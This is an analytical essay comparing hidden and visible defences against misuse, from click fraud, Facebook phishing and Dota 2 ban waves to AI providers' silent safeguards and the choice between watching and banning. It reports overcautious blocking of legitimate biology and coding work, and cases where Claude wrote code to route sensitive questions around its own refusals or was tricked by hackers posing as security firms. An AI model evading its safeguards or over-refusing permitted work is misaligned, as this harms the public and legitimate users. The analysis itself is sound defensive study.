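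Google told advertisers how many invalid clicks it had found each day but wouldn't say whether it had counted a particular click as valid. Tuzhilin sympathised with both sides. He thought advertisers had a right to know why they were paying for a click that looked fraudulent to them, but if Google told them, dishonest users could learn how its filters worked and commit fraud on a massive scale.

Tuzhilin traced this dilemma to the difficulty of defining an invalid click. Whether a click is fraudulent depends on what the person intended, which software can't observe. Google therefore needed practical rules, such as a time limit within which a second click on the same advert counts as accidental. A second click after a quarter of a second is probably a habit, while one after ten seconds may come from someone who went back for another look. Anyone who knew that the limit was one second could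 program a computer to click again just after it. But if Google kept the limit secret, advertisers couldn't check their bills. Tuzhilin called this the "Fundamental Problem" of charging by the click.

Tuzhilin saw two partial solutions. Google could persuade advertisers to trust it, which would be hard because Google earned money from every invalid click it missed. Alternatively, independent auditors could inspect the advertisers' own records.

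The investigation was a check of this kind. Tuzhilin looked for signs that Google had set its filters to make more money, and found that engineers had made the decisions without pressure from the business side, with two exceptions. One was a minor request to reinvestigate a blocked address because it belonged to an important customer. The more serious one involved the second click of an immediate double click, which Google charged advertisers for until March 2005. Ending the charge would noticeably reduce Google's revenue, and managers discussed the financial effects before they agreed to it. Tuzhilin couldn't see why the change had taken so long.

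Tuzhilin concluded that Google's efforts to fight click fraud were reasonable, and wrote of its refusal to explain the results of investigations, "I can understand this secrecy". But Tuzhilin couldn't show how accurate the filters were, because Google hadn't measured how many valid clicks they rejected or how many invalid ones they missed. Google argued that an unbiased sample would be extremely hard to get. Tuzhilin relied instead on indirect evidence. For example, only 2–3% of the clicks caught by a recently added filter had been missed by the others, and refunds had barely risen although complaints had increased dramatically. Tuzhilin considered this enough to conclude that the system worked reasonably well, but not enough to satisfy a scientist.

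The verdict also depended on Google's ability to repair its mistakes. When Google found that its filters had missed invalid clicks, it could refund the advertiser and improve the filters. If its investigators couldn't decide whether clicks were valid, it gave the advertiser the benefit of the doubt. Tuzhilin wrote that waiting for failures and then fixing them would be unacceptable where the damage is irreversible, as with terrorism.

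Google was more open with website owners whom it suspected but couldn't prove guilty. It warned them and gave them time to stop before it closed their accounts. When the evidence was strongest, it closed accounts at once.

### How Facebook controlled what attackers could see

Google kept its rules secret from advertisers as well as fraudsters. Facebook went further and tried to hide from some attackers that it had stopped them. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the automated system that protected the site and was then checking 25 billion actions a day.

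Facebook divided a typical attack into four phases. In "Attack", the attack spreads unnoticed. In "Detect", Facebook has noticed it and is preparing a response. In "Defense", the response works and the attacker hasn't yet found a way round it. In "Mutate", the attacker has realised that the response works and is changing the attack, after which the cycle starts again. Facebook wanted to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two as much as possible, until the attack no longer made money.

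To lengthen "Defense", Facebook made its response hard to see. Someone suspected of phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords) could still see the phishing messages they had sent, but the intended victims couldn't. As far as the phisher could tell, the messages had arrived and nobody had fallen for them.

To lengthen "Mutate", the phase in which attackers adapt, Facebook looked for features of an attack that were hard to change. Phishers had once used predictable subject lines, and when Facebook filtered these, they added punctuation and images to disguise the text. Facebook then focused more on the internet addresses that the messages came from, and the phishers had to use networks of hijacked computers. Hiding such a defence matters less, because an attacker who knows exactly what gave the attack away still has to make a difficult change.

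Stein and colleagues don't measure how much longer attackers took to adapt when Facebook hid its response, although Facebook had a suitable way to do so. It sometimes withheld a response from a small group of users to see how well a classifier was working. A phisher could check for a hidden response by sending a message to a second account and seeing whether it arrived. The cost of checking would therefore depend partly on the price of a second account, and fake accounts were relatively cheap. Facebook planned for such tests and tried to make their results misleading, but the paper doesn't explain how.

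Facebook was open with some of the users who caused trouble. These were real users who sent friend requests to lots of strangers or passed on chain letters without realising that this bothered people. Facebook told them how to use the site better, and Stein and colleagues report that this substantially improved behaviour over friend requests. A similar explanation would have warned a phisher to change tactics.

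### Ban waves and the Dota 2 trap

Game companies often delay banning players they catch using cheating software. They collect a list and ban everyone on it at once, in what players call a ban wave.

An immediate ban would help the people who write and sell cheat software work out what gave it away. Suppose they change one feature every day. If bans come the next day, the latest change is the most likely cause. If bans come four weeks later, any of 28 changes could be the cause, and customers who started at different times all lose their accounts together.

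Delaying action against cheaters harms honest players. Suppose 1,000 people a day start using a cheat. A company that acts after one day catches 1,000 of them but alerts the seller, who may fix the cheat before many others buy it. If the company waits three weeks, it can catch 21,000, but a growing number of games are unfair in the meantime. Facebook couldn't wait with phishing, because each stolen account helped the attack spread. Stein and colleagues would rather accept twice the false positive rate today than let an attack on 1,000 users grow to 100,000 by tomorrow.

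Valve combined delay with a honeypot, a type of trap, to catch cheaters in Dota 2, a competitive online game in which part of the map is hidden from each team. Some players were using software that read information the game held internally but didn't show on the screen. Once Valve understood how the software worked, it released an update with added data that the game would "never" read in normal play but the cheating software could, according to GameSpot's *Valve Bans More Than 40,000 Players In Huge Dota 2 Cheater Purge*. Valve could then identify cheaters by which accounts read that data.

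Valve then banned more than 40,000 accounts in one day. WIN.gg's *40000 cheaters banned from Dota 2 following massive honeypot* dates the bans to 21 February 2023. In the announcement, quoted by Kotaku Australia, Valve said the players had been cheating "over the last few weeks". PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap before banning them* gives the same total. All three reports rely on Valve's announcement, so they aren't independent counts.

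Valve kept the trap secret while it was collecting names and explained it publicly after the bans. WIN.gg describes the public explanation as unusual for a company that is normally very secretive about catching cheats. The timing makes sense because the secret was much less useful after the bans. The sellers then knew that something had exposed their customers and could search the update for it, and Valve was also working to close the weakness the software exploited.

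Unlike secrecy, publishing the method showed honest players that Valve was acting against cheating and warned cheaters that any future update might contain another trap. It also let outsiders judge the evidence. A ban for reading data that the game never uses is easier to defend than one based on suspiciously good performance, though a fault in the trap could still catch innocent people. WIN.gg reports that Valve expected no false positives.

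The case is strong evidence that a secret trap can identify many cheats, but weaker evidence that it reduces cheating. Valve counted accounts rather than people, and the reports don't compare the amount of cheating before and after. Dota 2 is free to play, so a banned player could start again with a new account, although they would lose the history and items on the old one.

### How AI services compare

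Whether an AI company can borrow these methods depends on how soon it finds out who was guilty, what happens if it misses someone, how easily a banned user can return, and who suffers from its mistakes. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Field | When the truth emerges | Harm from one missed case | Cost of a new account | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Often within weeks, when the cardholder complains | Usually limited and refundable | High for a checked bank account, low for a stolen card number | Banks, shops and cardholders |
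| Money laundering reports | After months or years, or never | From minor to very serious | High, because of identity checks | Mostly customers and victims of crime |
| Click fraud | Often never | Usually small and refundable | Moderate for website owners | Advertisers, website owners and Google |
| Phishing on Facebook | Often within hours, from users' reports | Can spread quickly | Low for fake accounts, higher for stolen ones | Users |
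| Cheating in Dota 2 | At once, if a trap catches it | Some unfair games | Low in money | Players |
| AI services | Often never | From trivial to catastrophic | Low for ordinary accounts, higher for vetted ones | Users and outside victims |

AI companies find it harder than banks or Facebook to learn whether someone has misused their service. A cardholder usually notices a stolen payment, and Facebook users can mark a phishing message as spam. The victim of a romance scam may never know that a chatbot wrote the messages, let alone which company's. A provider can test its classifiers on examples it has labelled, but it often can't discover what a real user did with an answer. Complaints from wrongly flagged users are therefore more useful to an AI company than to a bank, but a hidden defence prevents most of them.

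The harm from a missed case varies more in AI than in the other fields. Victims got all their money back in about 2.1 million of the roughly 3 million frauds involving a loss in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, according to the Home Office, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous virus. By Tuzhilin's reasoning, a provider shouldn't let someone keep getting help with a biological weapon just to make a later ban more informative. Distillation is closer to cheating in a game, because each additional answer does a little more damage and no single one is disastrous. A provider can more easily justify waiting a few weeks in distillation cases if it then catches the whole network.

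Many AI attackers can easily replace banned accounts, as Alibaba's move from one pool of thousands of fraudulent accounts to another suggests. For these attackers, what a ban reveals about the defence can matter more than the lost account, which strengthens the case for delaying bans and hiding what triggered them. If accounts are hard to replace, the provider can explain more, because attackers risk losing something valuable each time they probe its defences. Facebook tried to make accounts for software developers harder to replace by keeping them scarce and requiring extra verification, according to its *Spam fighting scale recap* (2015), because its engineers reasoned that spammers give up on unprofitable campaigns.

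The other fields also differ from AI in how much the defender loses from its own mistakes. A bank that wrongly declines a card loses the fees on that sale and annoys a customer, and a bank that misses a fraud may have to refund it, so banks have reasons to avoid both errors. Google could credit an advertiser for a bad click. An AI company may lose a subscriber if it wrongly blocks someone, but it doesn't normally pay for work spoiled by an answer it silently weakened, and the scammers it misses usually rob people who aren't its customers.

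## Who is harmed when a defence flags the wrong person?

In the earlier example of a trap inside a chatbot, the honest people caught outnumbered the attackers by about 11 to 1. This ratio gets worse as attackers become rarer. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10 million users are attackers, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest people, so a flagged user has less than a 1% chance of being an attacker.

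If attackers were a hundred times as common, at 1 in 1,000, the same classifier would catch about 9,000 of them and nearly half of its flags would be correct. That rate may be realistic for spam, but for biological weapons even 1 in 100,000 is probably too high.

False positives affect some users more than others. People who want help with essays or recipes seldom write anything that resembles an attack, but security researchers and biologists may do so every day. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of all users, and all of them came from the 1% who work in such fields, it would flag one in ten people in those fields.

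### When would a hidden defence do less harm?

In the statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic argued that its hidden safeguard of June 2026 could make fewer mistakes than a visible one. It published no error rates for either design, so outsiders don't know how big the advantage was. If hiding the defence in the example lowered the false positive rate to 0.01% while still catching 90 attackers, the provider would wrongly flag about 1,000 people instead of 10,000.

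Suppose a hidden defence makes 1,000 errors and a visible one makes 10,000. The hidden defence does less harm in total if its errors are, on average, less than ten times as harmful as the visible defence's errors.

Whether a hidden defence does more harm than a visible one depends on what people do with the weakened answers. Suppose a visible block takes up ten minutes of an honest user's time while they reword the request or open another company's chatbot. The two defences then do equal harm if the hidden defence's errors waste 100 minutes on average. Some people who get a weakened answer will lose nothing, because they were only curious or the answer was good enough. Others will build on it and lose an eight-hour day. If those are the only two outcomes, the hidden defence does more harm once about 21% of the people it wrongly flags lose the day.

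Someone who gets a silently weakened answer may spend the afternoon rewriting a prompt that was fine, or drop a good idea because the answer made it look unworkable. Without an appeal, the error may also last longer. Suppose a hidden defence makes a tenth as many errors as a visible one, but each error lasts ten weeks, while complaints get the visible errors fixed within a week. The hidden defence then does at least as much harm overall, even if each week of a hidden error is no worse than a week of a visible one.

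*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises a concern besides the loss of complaints that could help correct the classifier. A silent safeguard could gradually cover more subjects without outsiders noticing. Users might see the model getting worse at something, but they couldn't tell whether the safeguard had expanded or the model itself had changed.

A provider can partly replace complaints with its own reviews, and a narrow defence makes this easier because it flags fewer accounts. If each account takes 15 minutes to review, the hidden defence in the example requires about 270 hours of staff time and the visible one about 2,500. But the reviewer sees only the conversation, which may not show that a penetration tester's client agreed to the test. A tester who complains can provide evidence of that agreement.

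### Fable 5's visible mistakes

Many of Claude Fable 5's false positives were deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked", knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the launch for weeks or months while Anthropic built a more precise classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though Fable 5 was answering it normally soon afterwards.

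The classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. An attacker whose wording gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only the harmless material in the margin. A defence that people can probe needs this margin, and honest users have harmless requests blocked as a result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than at any of the company's earlier launches.

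Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough. Before the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other companies, they could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the classifier interrupts programmers more often to block help that attackers could get from other models.

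At launch, fallbacks affected up to 5% of sessions, but their effect varied widely between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of the model, gives two examples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The loss was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to it, and the overall pass rate was 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

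The testers could separate the two groups of tasks only because the fallback was visible. If the switch had been hidden, they would have had only the 22.0% figure and might have concluded that Fable 5 was slightly weaker than it is.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should now see far fewer fallbacks, and doctors should get more help with clinical work. Some mistakes remain. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and reports that harmless requests had stopped some sessions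 mid-task.

If the visible classifier in the example also made 85% fewer errors, it would wrongly flag 1,500 people instead of 10,000. A hidden defence with 1,000 errors would then do less harm only if each hidden error was less than 1.5 times as bad as a visible one, rather than 10 times. Anthropic doesn't say how much users' complaints contributed to the update, but it asks for more of them.

The 85% reduction applies mostly to easy questions, though. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said the same update made the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, and Anthropic admitted in August that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company says it is deliberately blocking legitimate scientists in these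 fields, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help them unless the policy changed.

Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a looser cybersecurity rule rather than a better classifier, because the company now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously restricted. Penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still trigger a switch to a weaker model.

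Professionals can apply for vetted access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, but in September only a set of US organisations had it. A virologist in Brazil who sees a notice learns why the answer is weaker but still can't get the better one from Anthropic. The virologist can at least look elsewhere, as some customers have. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

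### What shadowbanning does to people who were never targeted

No comparable figures exist for hidden errors in AI services. The closest large body of evidence comes from shadowbanning, in which a social media company secretly limits how many people can see a user's posts. Facebook did something similar when it let phishers see messages that their victims never received.

In a US survey of 1,006 social media users, 9.2% said a platform had shadowbanned them, according to The Conversation. The survey came from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a campaign group. Thakur, CDT's research director, writes in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that these users were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. They most often blamed their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%). These percentages are rough because the group had only about 93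 people.

People from opposite political camps have complained that social media platforms quietly suppress them. According to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, Republican politicians have accused Twitter of this since at least 2018, when its search bar briefly stopped suggesting several of their names, and Black Lives Matter activists have accused TikTok since 2020. Thomas (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes similar reports from people who post about abortion.

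These accounts show that people feel targeted, but they can't show how often a platform has limited someone, because users see only a fall in views or replies, which can have many causes.

Reddit uses shadowbans extensively, and users who suspect they have one can post in the forum r/ShadowBan, where an automated program tells them whether they do. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 posts there from 52,539 users over about a decade. Only 3,247 of the posts, or 3.4%, came from users with a shadowban.

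The researchers also contacted 500 recent posters to ask what had made them suspicious. The most common reason, given by 16%, was that their posts had attracted less attention than they expected. Others had written something controversial or run into a technical fault.

People who post on r/ShadowBan aren't typical Reddit users, and some may have posted just to see how the forum worked. Some of the "false" suspicions may also have been partly right, because Reddit can secretly remove a single post without shadowbanning its author, and 10.6% of those surveyed mentioned a removed post. Even so, the numbers are evidence that people who have heard of a hidden response will often blame it for ordinary disappointments.

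The forum also shows why a platform can't easily reassure honest users. Spammers could use the same program that found so many people weren't shadowbanned to find out whether their own accounts were.

A company's denial doesn't settle whether it limited someone's account. Twitter said it didn't shadowban and sometimes blamed bugs when users found that it had limited their visibility. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) collected data on more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles and found the bug explanation statistically unlikely. Limited accounts tended to cluster among people who interacted with one another, which random faults wouldn't readily explain. In the CDT survey and interviews, people often felt that companies were gaslighting them with their public denials.

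Outside researchers can easily make the opposite mistake and find suppression where there is none. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, recorded hourly views for 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts in April 2026. When they treated all 556,946 readings as separate evidence, one side appeared to get less reach, and the calculated odds of such a gap arising by chance were less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

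That calculation was badly misleading because a video's view count at three o'clock is almost the same as at two, so a hundred readings of one video amount to far fewer than a hundred independent observations. When Ibrahim and Girmay compared accounts instead, they found no significant difference in reach on any topic. Differences in audience size and language explained most of the remaining gap. Ibrahim and Girmay could rule out moderate or large suppression of one side, but not small effects or the demotion of individual posts.

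An ordinary user has far less data than that. Ibrahim and Girmay report that, in the CDT survey, 44% of those who believed they had been shadowbanned inferred this from a drop in engagement, and 42% checked from a second account. They also cite a study of about 25,000 US Twitter accounts, which found that shadowbans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots.

People who wrongly suspect a hidden penalty may still change what they do. Ibrahim and Girmay describe research in which TikTok users altered their posts to test or avoid a penalty they only suspected. Suchow and colleagues warn that people who think a platform is biased against their group may stop posting on certain subjects. Researchers at the University of Michigan found users testing one another's suspicions and sharing the results, which takes time whether or not the platform has limited them.

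Within a day of Fable 5's launch, the forum essay's author asked many friends who worked on AI safety whether the silent safeguard would affect their research. Almost none could tell, and they were extremely hesitant to use the model, so they lost its help even though the classifier hadn't flagged anything.

This harm belongs in the break-even calculation. Suppose that for each of the 1,000 honest users the hidden defence flags, 28 others wrongly suspect that it has flagged them, as on Reddit, and that each false suspicion does a tenth as much harm as a visible block. The 28,000 suspicions then do as much harm as 2,800 visible blocks, so the hidden defence breaks even when each of its actual errors is 7.2 times as bad as a visible one, instead of ten times. If the visible classifier had improved by 85%, it would make 1,500 errors, and the suspicions alone would do more harm than all of them.

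The ratio of 28 comes from a forum that attracts suspicious people, and the true figure for a chatbot could be much lower. It would also depend on the subject, because a hidden defence would worry millions of people if it affected coding but few if it affected only requests about nerve agents.

### When must a company tell the user?

European law gives wrongly flagged people some rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. In the best-known case, Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student, posted a criticism of the European Commission on X in October 2023. X's automated systems for finding posts associated with child sexual exploitation wrongly flagged his account, and the company hid it from search suggestions without telling him.

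Mekić took X to court that month. On 12 January 2024, three months after the post, X's representative wrote to him that the post had led to a temporary restriction, which X had lifted, and that the post hadn't broken any rule after all. An English translation of the judgment from Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024) records the letter.

On 5 July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had breached the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) by hiding a user's account without telling them (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). It also found a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, knew of no earlier ruling on shadowbanning or award of damages under the DSA. Pinsent Masons reports that the court later upheld penalty payments against X for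 failing to meet its obligations.

Article 17 of the DSA covers hosting services, which store information that users provide. A hosting service must give a user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" if it hides or demotes their content, or suspends the service or their account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the statement must include details of the restriction and the facts behind it. It must also cite the law or term relied on, disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision.

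The user must get the statement no later than the day the restriction starts. A company can therefore watch an account in secret before acting, but it can't hide the restriction from the user. The duty doesn't apply if the company has no contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive commercial material sent in bulk, which covers much spam.

Techdirt objects that Article 17 has effectively outlawed shadowbanning, which websites relied on to deal with trolls. The exception for spam doesn't cover someone who writes a few abusive posts by hand, and a notice prompts that person to open a new account. CDT proposes a compromise in which companies would shadowban only when strictly necessary for safety and publish every circumstance in which they do it. That wouldn't satisfy Article 17, which also requires a notice to the affected user.

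It is not yet settled how far this applies to AI chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million, according to PPC Land (2026). Slaughter and May (2026) say OpenAI must comply with the strictest tier of rules by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the resulting questions to be answered only as the Commission begins its supervision.

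Designation as a search engine doesn't in itself bring in Article 17, which requires a company to signal each use of a defence, because a search engine isn't automatically a hosting service. It does bring in Article 14, which requires any intermediary service to describe in its terms how it restricts what users provide, including any automated decisions. A company whose chatbot is subject only to Article 14 would therefore have to announce its defences but could use them without signalling each use.

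If a court decides that a chatbot is a hosting service because it stores users' conversations or the custom versions they share, Article 17 would apply whatever the service's size, so it could cover Claude as well as ChatGPT. A company that closed an account would then clearly have to give the user a statement of reasons. The wording covers silent degradation less clearly, because the company changes the model's answer and not the user's own text. A court might treat silent degradation as suspending part of the service, but none appears to have ruled on it.

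The GDPR covers any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, whether or not it provides hosting. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has agreed to it, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A court in Ghent applied duties of this kind to shadowbanning, finding that Meta had failed to disclose that it made automated decisions, how they worked and what consequences they had.

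For most chatbot users, the difficulty in relying on Article 22 of the GDPR is showing that a decision had a significant effect on them. A ban that cost a freelance programmer a month's income might qualify, but a single fallback during someone's homework wouldn't. Article 22 also doesn't apply if trained staff make a genuine decision after the classifier flags an account. The rights belong to individuals, so a company that loses access can't claim them.

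In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what explanation people can ask for when a decision is automated. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which wouldn't properly explain the result. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach it. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be.

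In misuse detection, explaining what would have changed a decision gives a person probing the classifier the information they want. If a provider told a banned user that the account would have passed with fewer requests about one topic, or with an older payment card, an attacker could change those details on the next account.

The court ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. An AI company could similarly defend a flag before an independent body without describing its classifier to the person flagged. But the ruling concerned credit scores, and nobody appears to have tested it on a misuse classifier.

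EU and national laws can also limit access to personal data to protect criminal investigations, much as banks must keep money laundering reports secret. Outside the EU, many users have no general right to be notified. Thomas writes that creators in the US don't receive a notification and find out when their posts stop getting the usual response.

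## When is it better to watch a suspected attacker than to block them?

Banning a suspected attacker ends misuse on that account at once, but it also alerts them that they need to move and cuts off the provider's view of what they do next. If the provider secretly watches them first, it may find their other accounts, methods and victims, but they may do more harm in the meantime. European law may require a provider to tell users when it restricts their accounts, but it doesn't stop the provider from watching them first.

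### Ten linked accounts

Suppose a fraudster runs ten accounts and the provider has noticed one of them. If the provider bans that account immediately, it takes another 30 days to find the other nine, which allows 9 × 30 = 270 account-days of misuse. If it watches the first account for 10 days, uses it to trace the rest and bans all ten together, it allows 10 × 10 = 100 account-days. Watching would still allow less misuse than an immediate ban if tracing the accounts took 26 days.

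This comparison is sensitive to how much the watch uncovers and how the fraudster reacts.

| What happens | Account-days of misuse over 30 days |
|---|---|
| The provider bans one account at once, and nine carry on | 270 |
| It watches for 10 days, then bans all ten | 100 |
| It watches for 10 days, but finds and bans only six | 180 |
| It watches for 10 days and bans all ten, but the fraudster replaces them 3 days later | 270 |
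| It bans one account a day, starting today, and the fraudster doesn't notice | 45 |

In the fourth row, watching is still better than an immediate ban, but only by 27 account-days instead of 170. A fraudster who can replace ten accounts in three days can also replace one, so an immediate ban would now allow 297 account-days. The advantage of watching is larger if the provider has learned enough to recognise the replacements.

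The last row is the best outcome, but the first ban might alert the fraudster, who could then hide the other nine accounts and bring the total back to 270. If the probability of this is *p*, the average total is 45 + 225*p*, which is more than 100 when *p* is above about 24%. A provider that thinks the probability is higher than that should wait and ban all the accounts together, as game companies do with cheats.

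Counting account-days treats every day of misuse as equally harmful. Suppose that on the sixth day of the watch, the owner of the first account does something as harmful as 1,000 ordinary account-days, which an immediate ban would have prevented. Watching then allows harm equal to 1,100 ordinary account-days, compared with 270 for banning.

The provider has to choose before it knows whether this will happen. If it estimates a 10% chance of such an act during the watch, the average harm from watching rises from 100 to 200 account-days, which is still less than the 270 from banning at once. If the act would be as harmful as 10,000 account-days, the average rises to 1,100 and the provider should ban at once. At the same 10% chance, watching and banning do equal harm on average if the act is as harmful as 1,700 account-days.

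This reasoning applies when the danger comes mainly from the account the provider has already found. If any of the ten accounts could be used to do something terrible, closing one and losing track of the other nine may be riskier than watching them all.

A provider can also keep an account open while refusing its most dangerous requests. The refusals reveal some information, but an attacker who is used to refusals may not realise that anyone is investigating.

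### Ten days in September 2025

Anthropic faced this choice in mid-September 2025, when it detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the break-ins succeeded.

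During its ten-day investigation, the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. This was closer to the last row of the table than to a long watch followed by a single ban.

Anthropic would probably have learned much less if it had only closed the first account. It had to identify the targets before it could warn them. It also learned that the hackers had won Claude's help by posing as employees of legitimate security firms, and found signs that they had passed their access to other teams. Claude had sometimes given the hackers false results, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic later improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

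Some of this may have come from records Anthropic already had, though, and Anthropic doesn't distinguish between what it learned by watching the Chinese group live and what it found in old logs. Banning an account needn't erase its history. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers. A defender who bans an attacker immediately loses only the chance to see what the attacker would have done next on that account.

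It also doesn't give the number of accounts, the date of each ban or the number of break-ins during the ten days. Outsiders therefore can't work out whether a faster ban would have stopped any victims from losing their data during the investigation.

An AI-assisted hacker can do a lot of damage in ten days. In one of the 2026 cases that Anthropic describes, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Others broke into a software company and stole its data in bulk within hours. Each day spent watching such attackers can therefore allow far more damage than it would have when people did all the work by hand.

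### What the 2026 investigations found

A biology case from the same review shows what a provider can miss if it stops at blocking a request. In May 2026 someone asked Claude for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that was secretly giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

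Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that had disguised the traffic's origin, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

Anthropic then learned more from the operator's new activity. The platform's developer had changed it to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, and had written a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. The virus research had also moved beyond the proposal. This weakens the argument for delaying a ban, since a provider that can recognise a returning attacker may keep learning after closing the first accounts. But the operator also benefited from the continued access. Claude wrote much of the code for avoiding its own refusals, after the developer described it as a fix for overcautious refusals, and gave editorial help with the research.

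A weapons group in northern Yemen revealed even more. Its members used Claude to write guidance software, test-fired a rocket, and returned within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. Governments usually have to piece such information together from wreckage. However, Anthropic has evidence that before the group was banned, it had built simulation tools that work without Claude, so the ban couldn't take away everything it had gained. An earlier ban might have left the group with less, but Anthropic doesn't say when it first suspected the group.

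Watching does less harm when the attackers aren't achieving much. Most of the propaganda that Anthropic found in its influence cases attracted little or no genuine attention. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. Banning the accounts one at a time would have done little, and waiting a few more days would probably have done limited damage, since hardly anyone read the stories. Anthropic banned the accounts and built detection around the person's habits because it expected them to return.

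Tracing a whole network can also bring in accounts used only for harmless work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was building software for attack drones, but eight of them had done only ordinary freelance jobs. In its weapons cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the people responsible. That makes sense when the same people control all the accounts, but a mistaken link would get an unconnected freelancer banned.

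Companies can pass on what they learn, and a company that bans an account immediately, without investigating further, has less to share. Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda operation after OpenAI told it about banned users who had returned to OpenAI's own service. OpenAI also tied thousands of accounts to one distillation campaign, a pattern that nobody could see by judging each account separately, though we can't tell from the number of accounts how long OpenAI left any of them open. Google published its own tracker of distillation attacks in 2026.

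These disclosures may make watching look better than it is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. It doesn't count the investigations that found nothing, or the victims harmed between the first warning sign and the ban. To compare watching with blocking, outsiders would need at least the dates of the first flag, the first ban and the last ban, and the harm done in between.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

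On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* lists the victims as her mother and half-brother, five students and an educator. She also injured about 25 people before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

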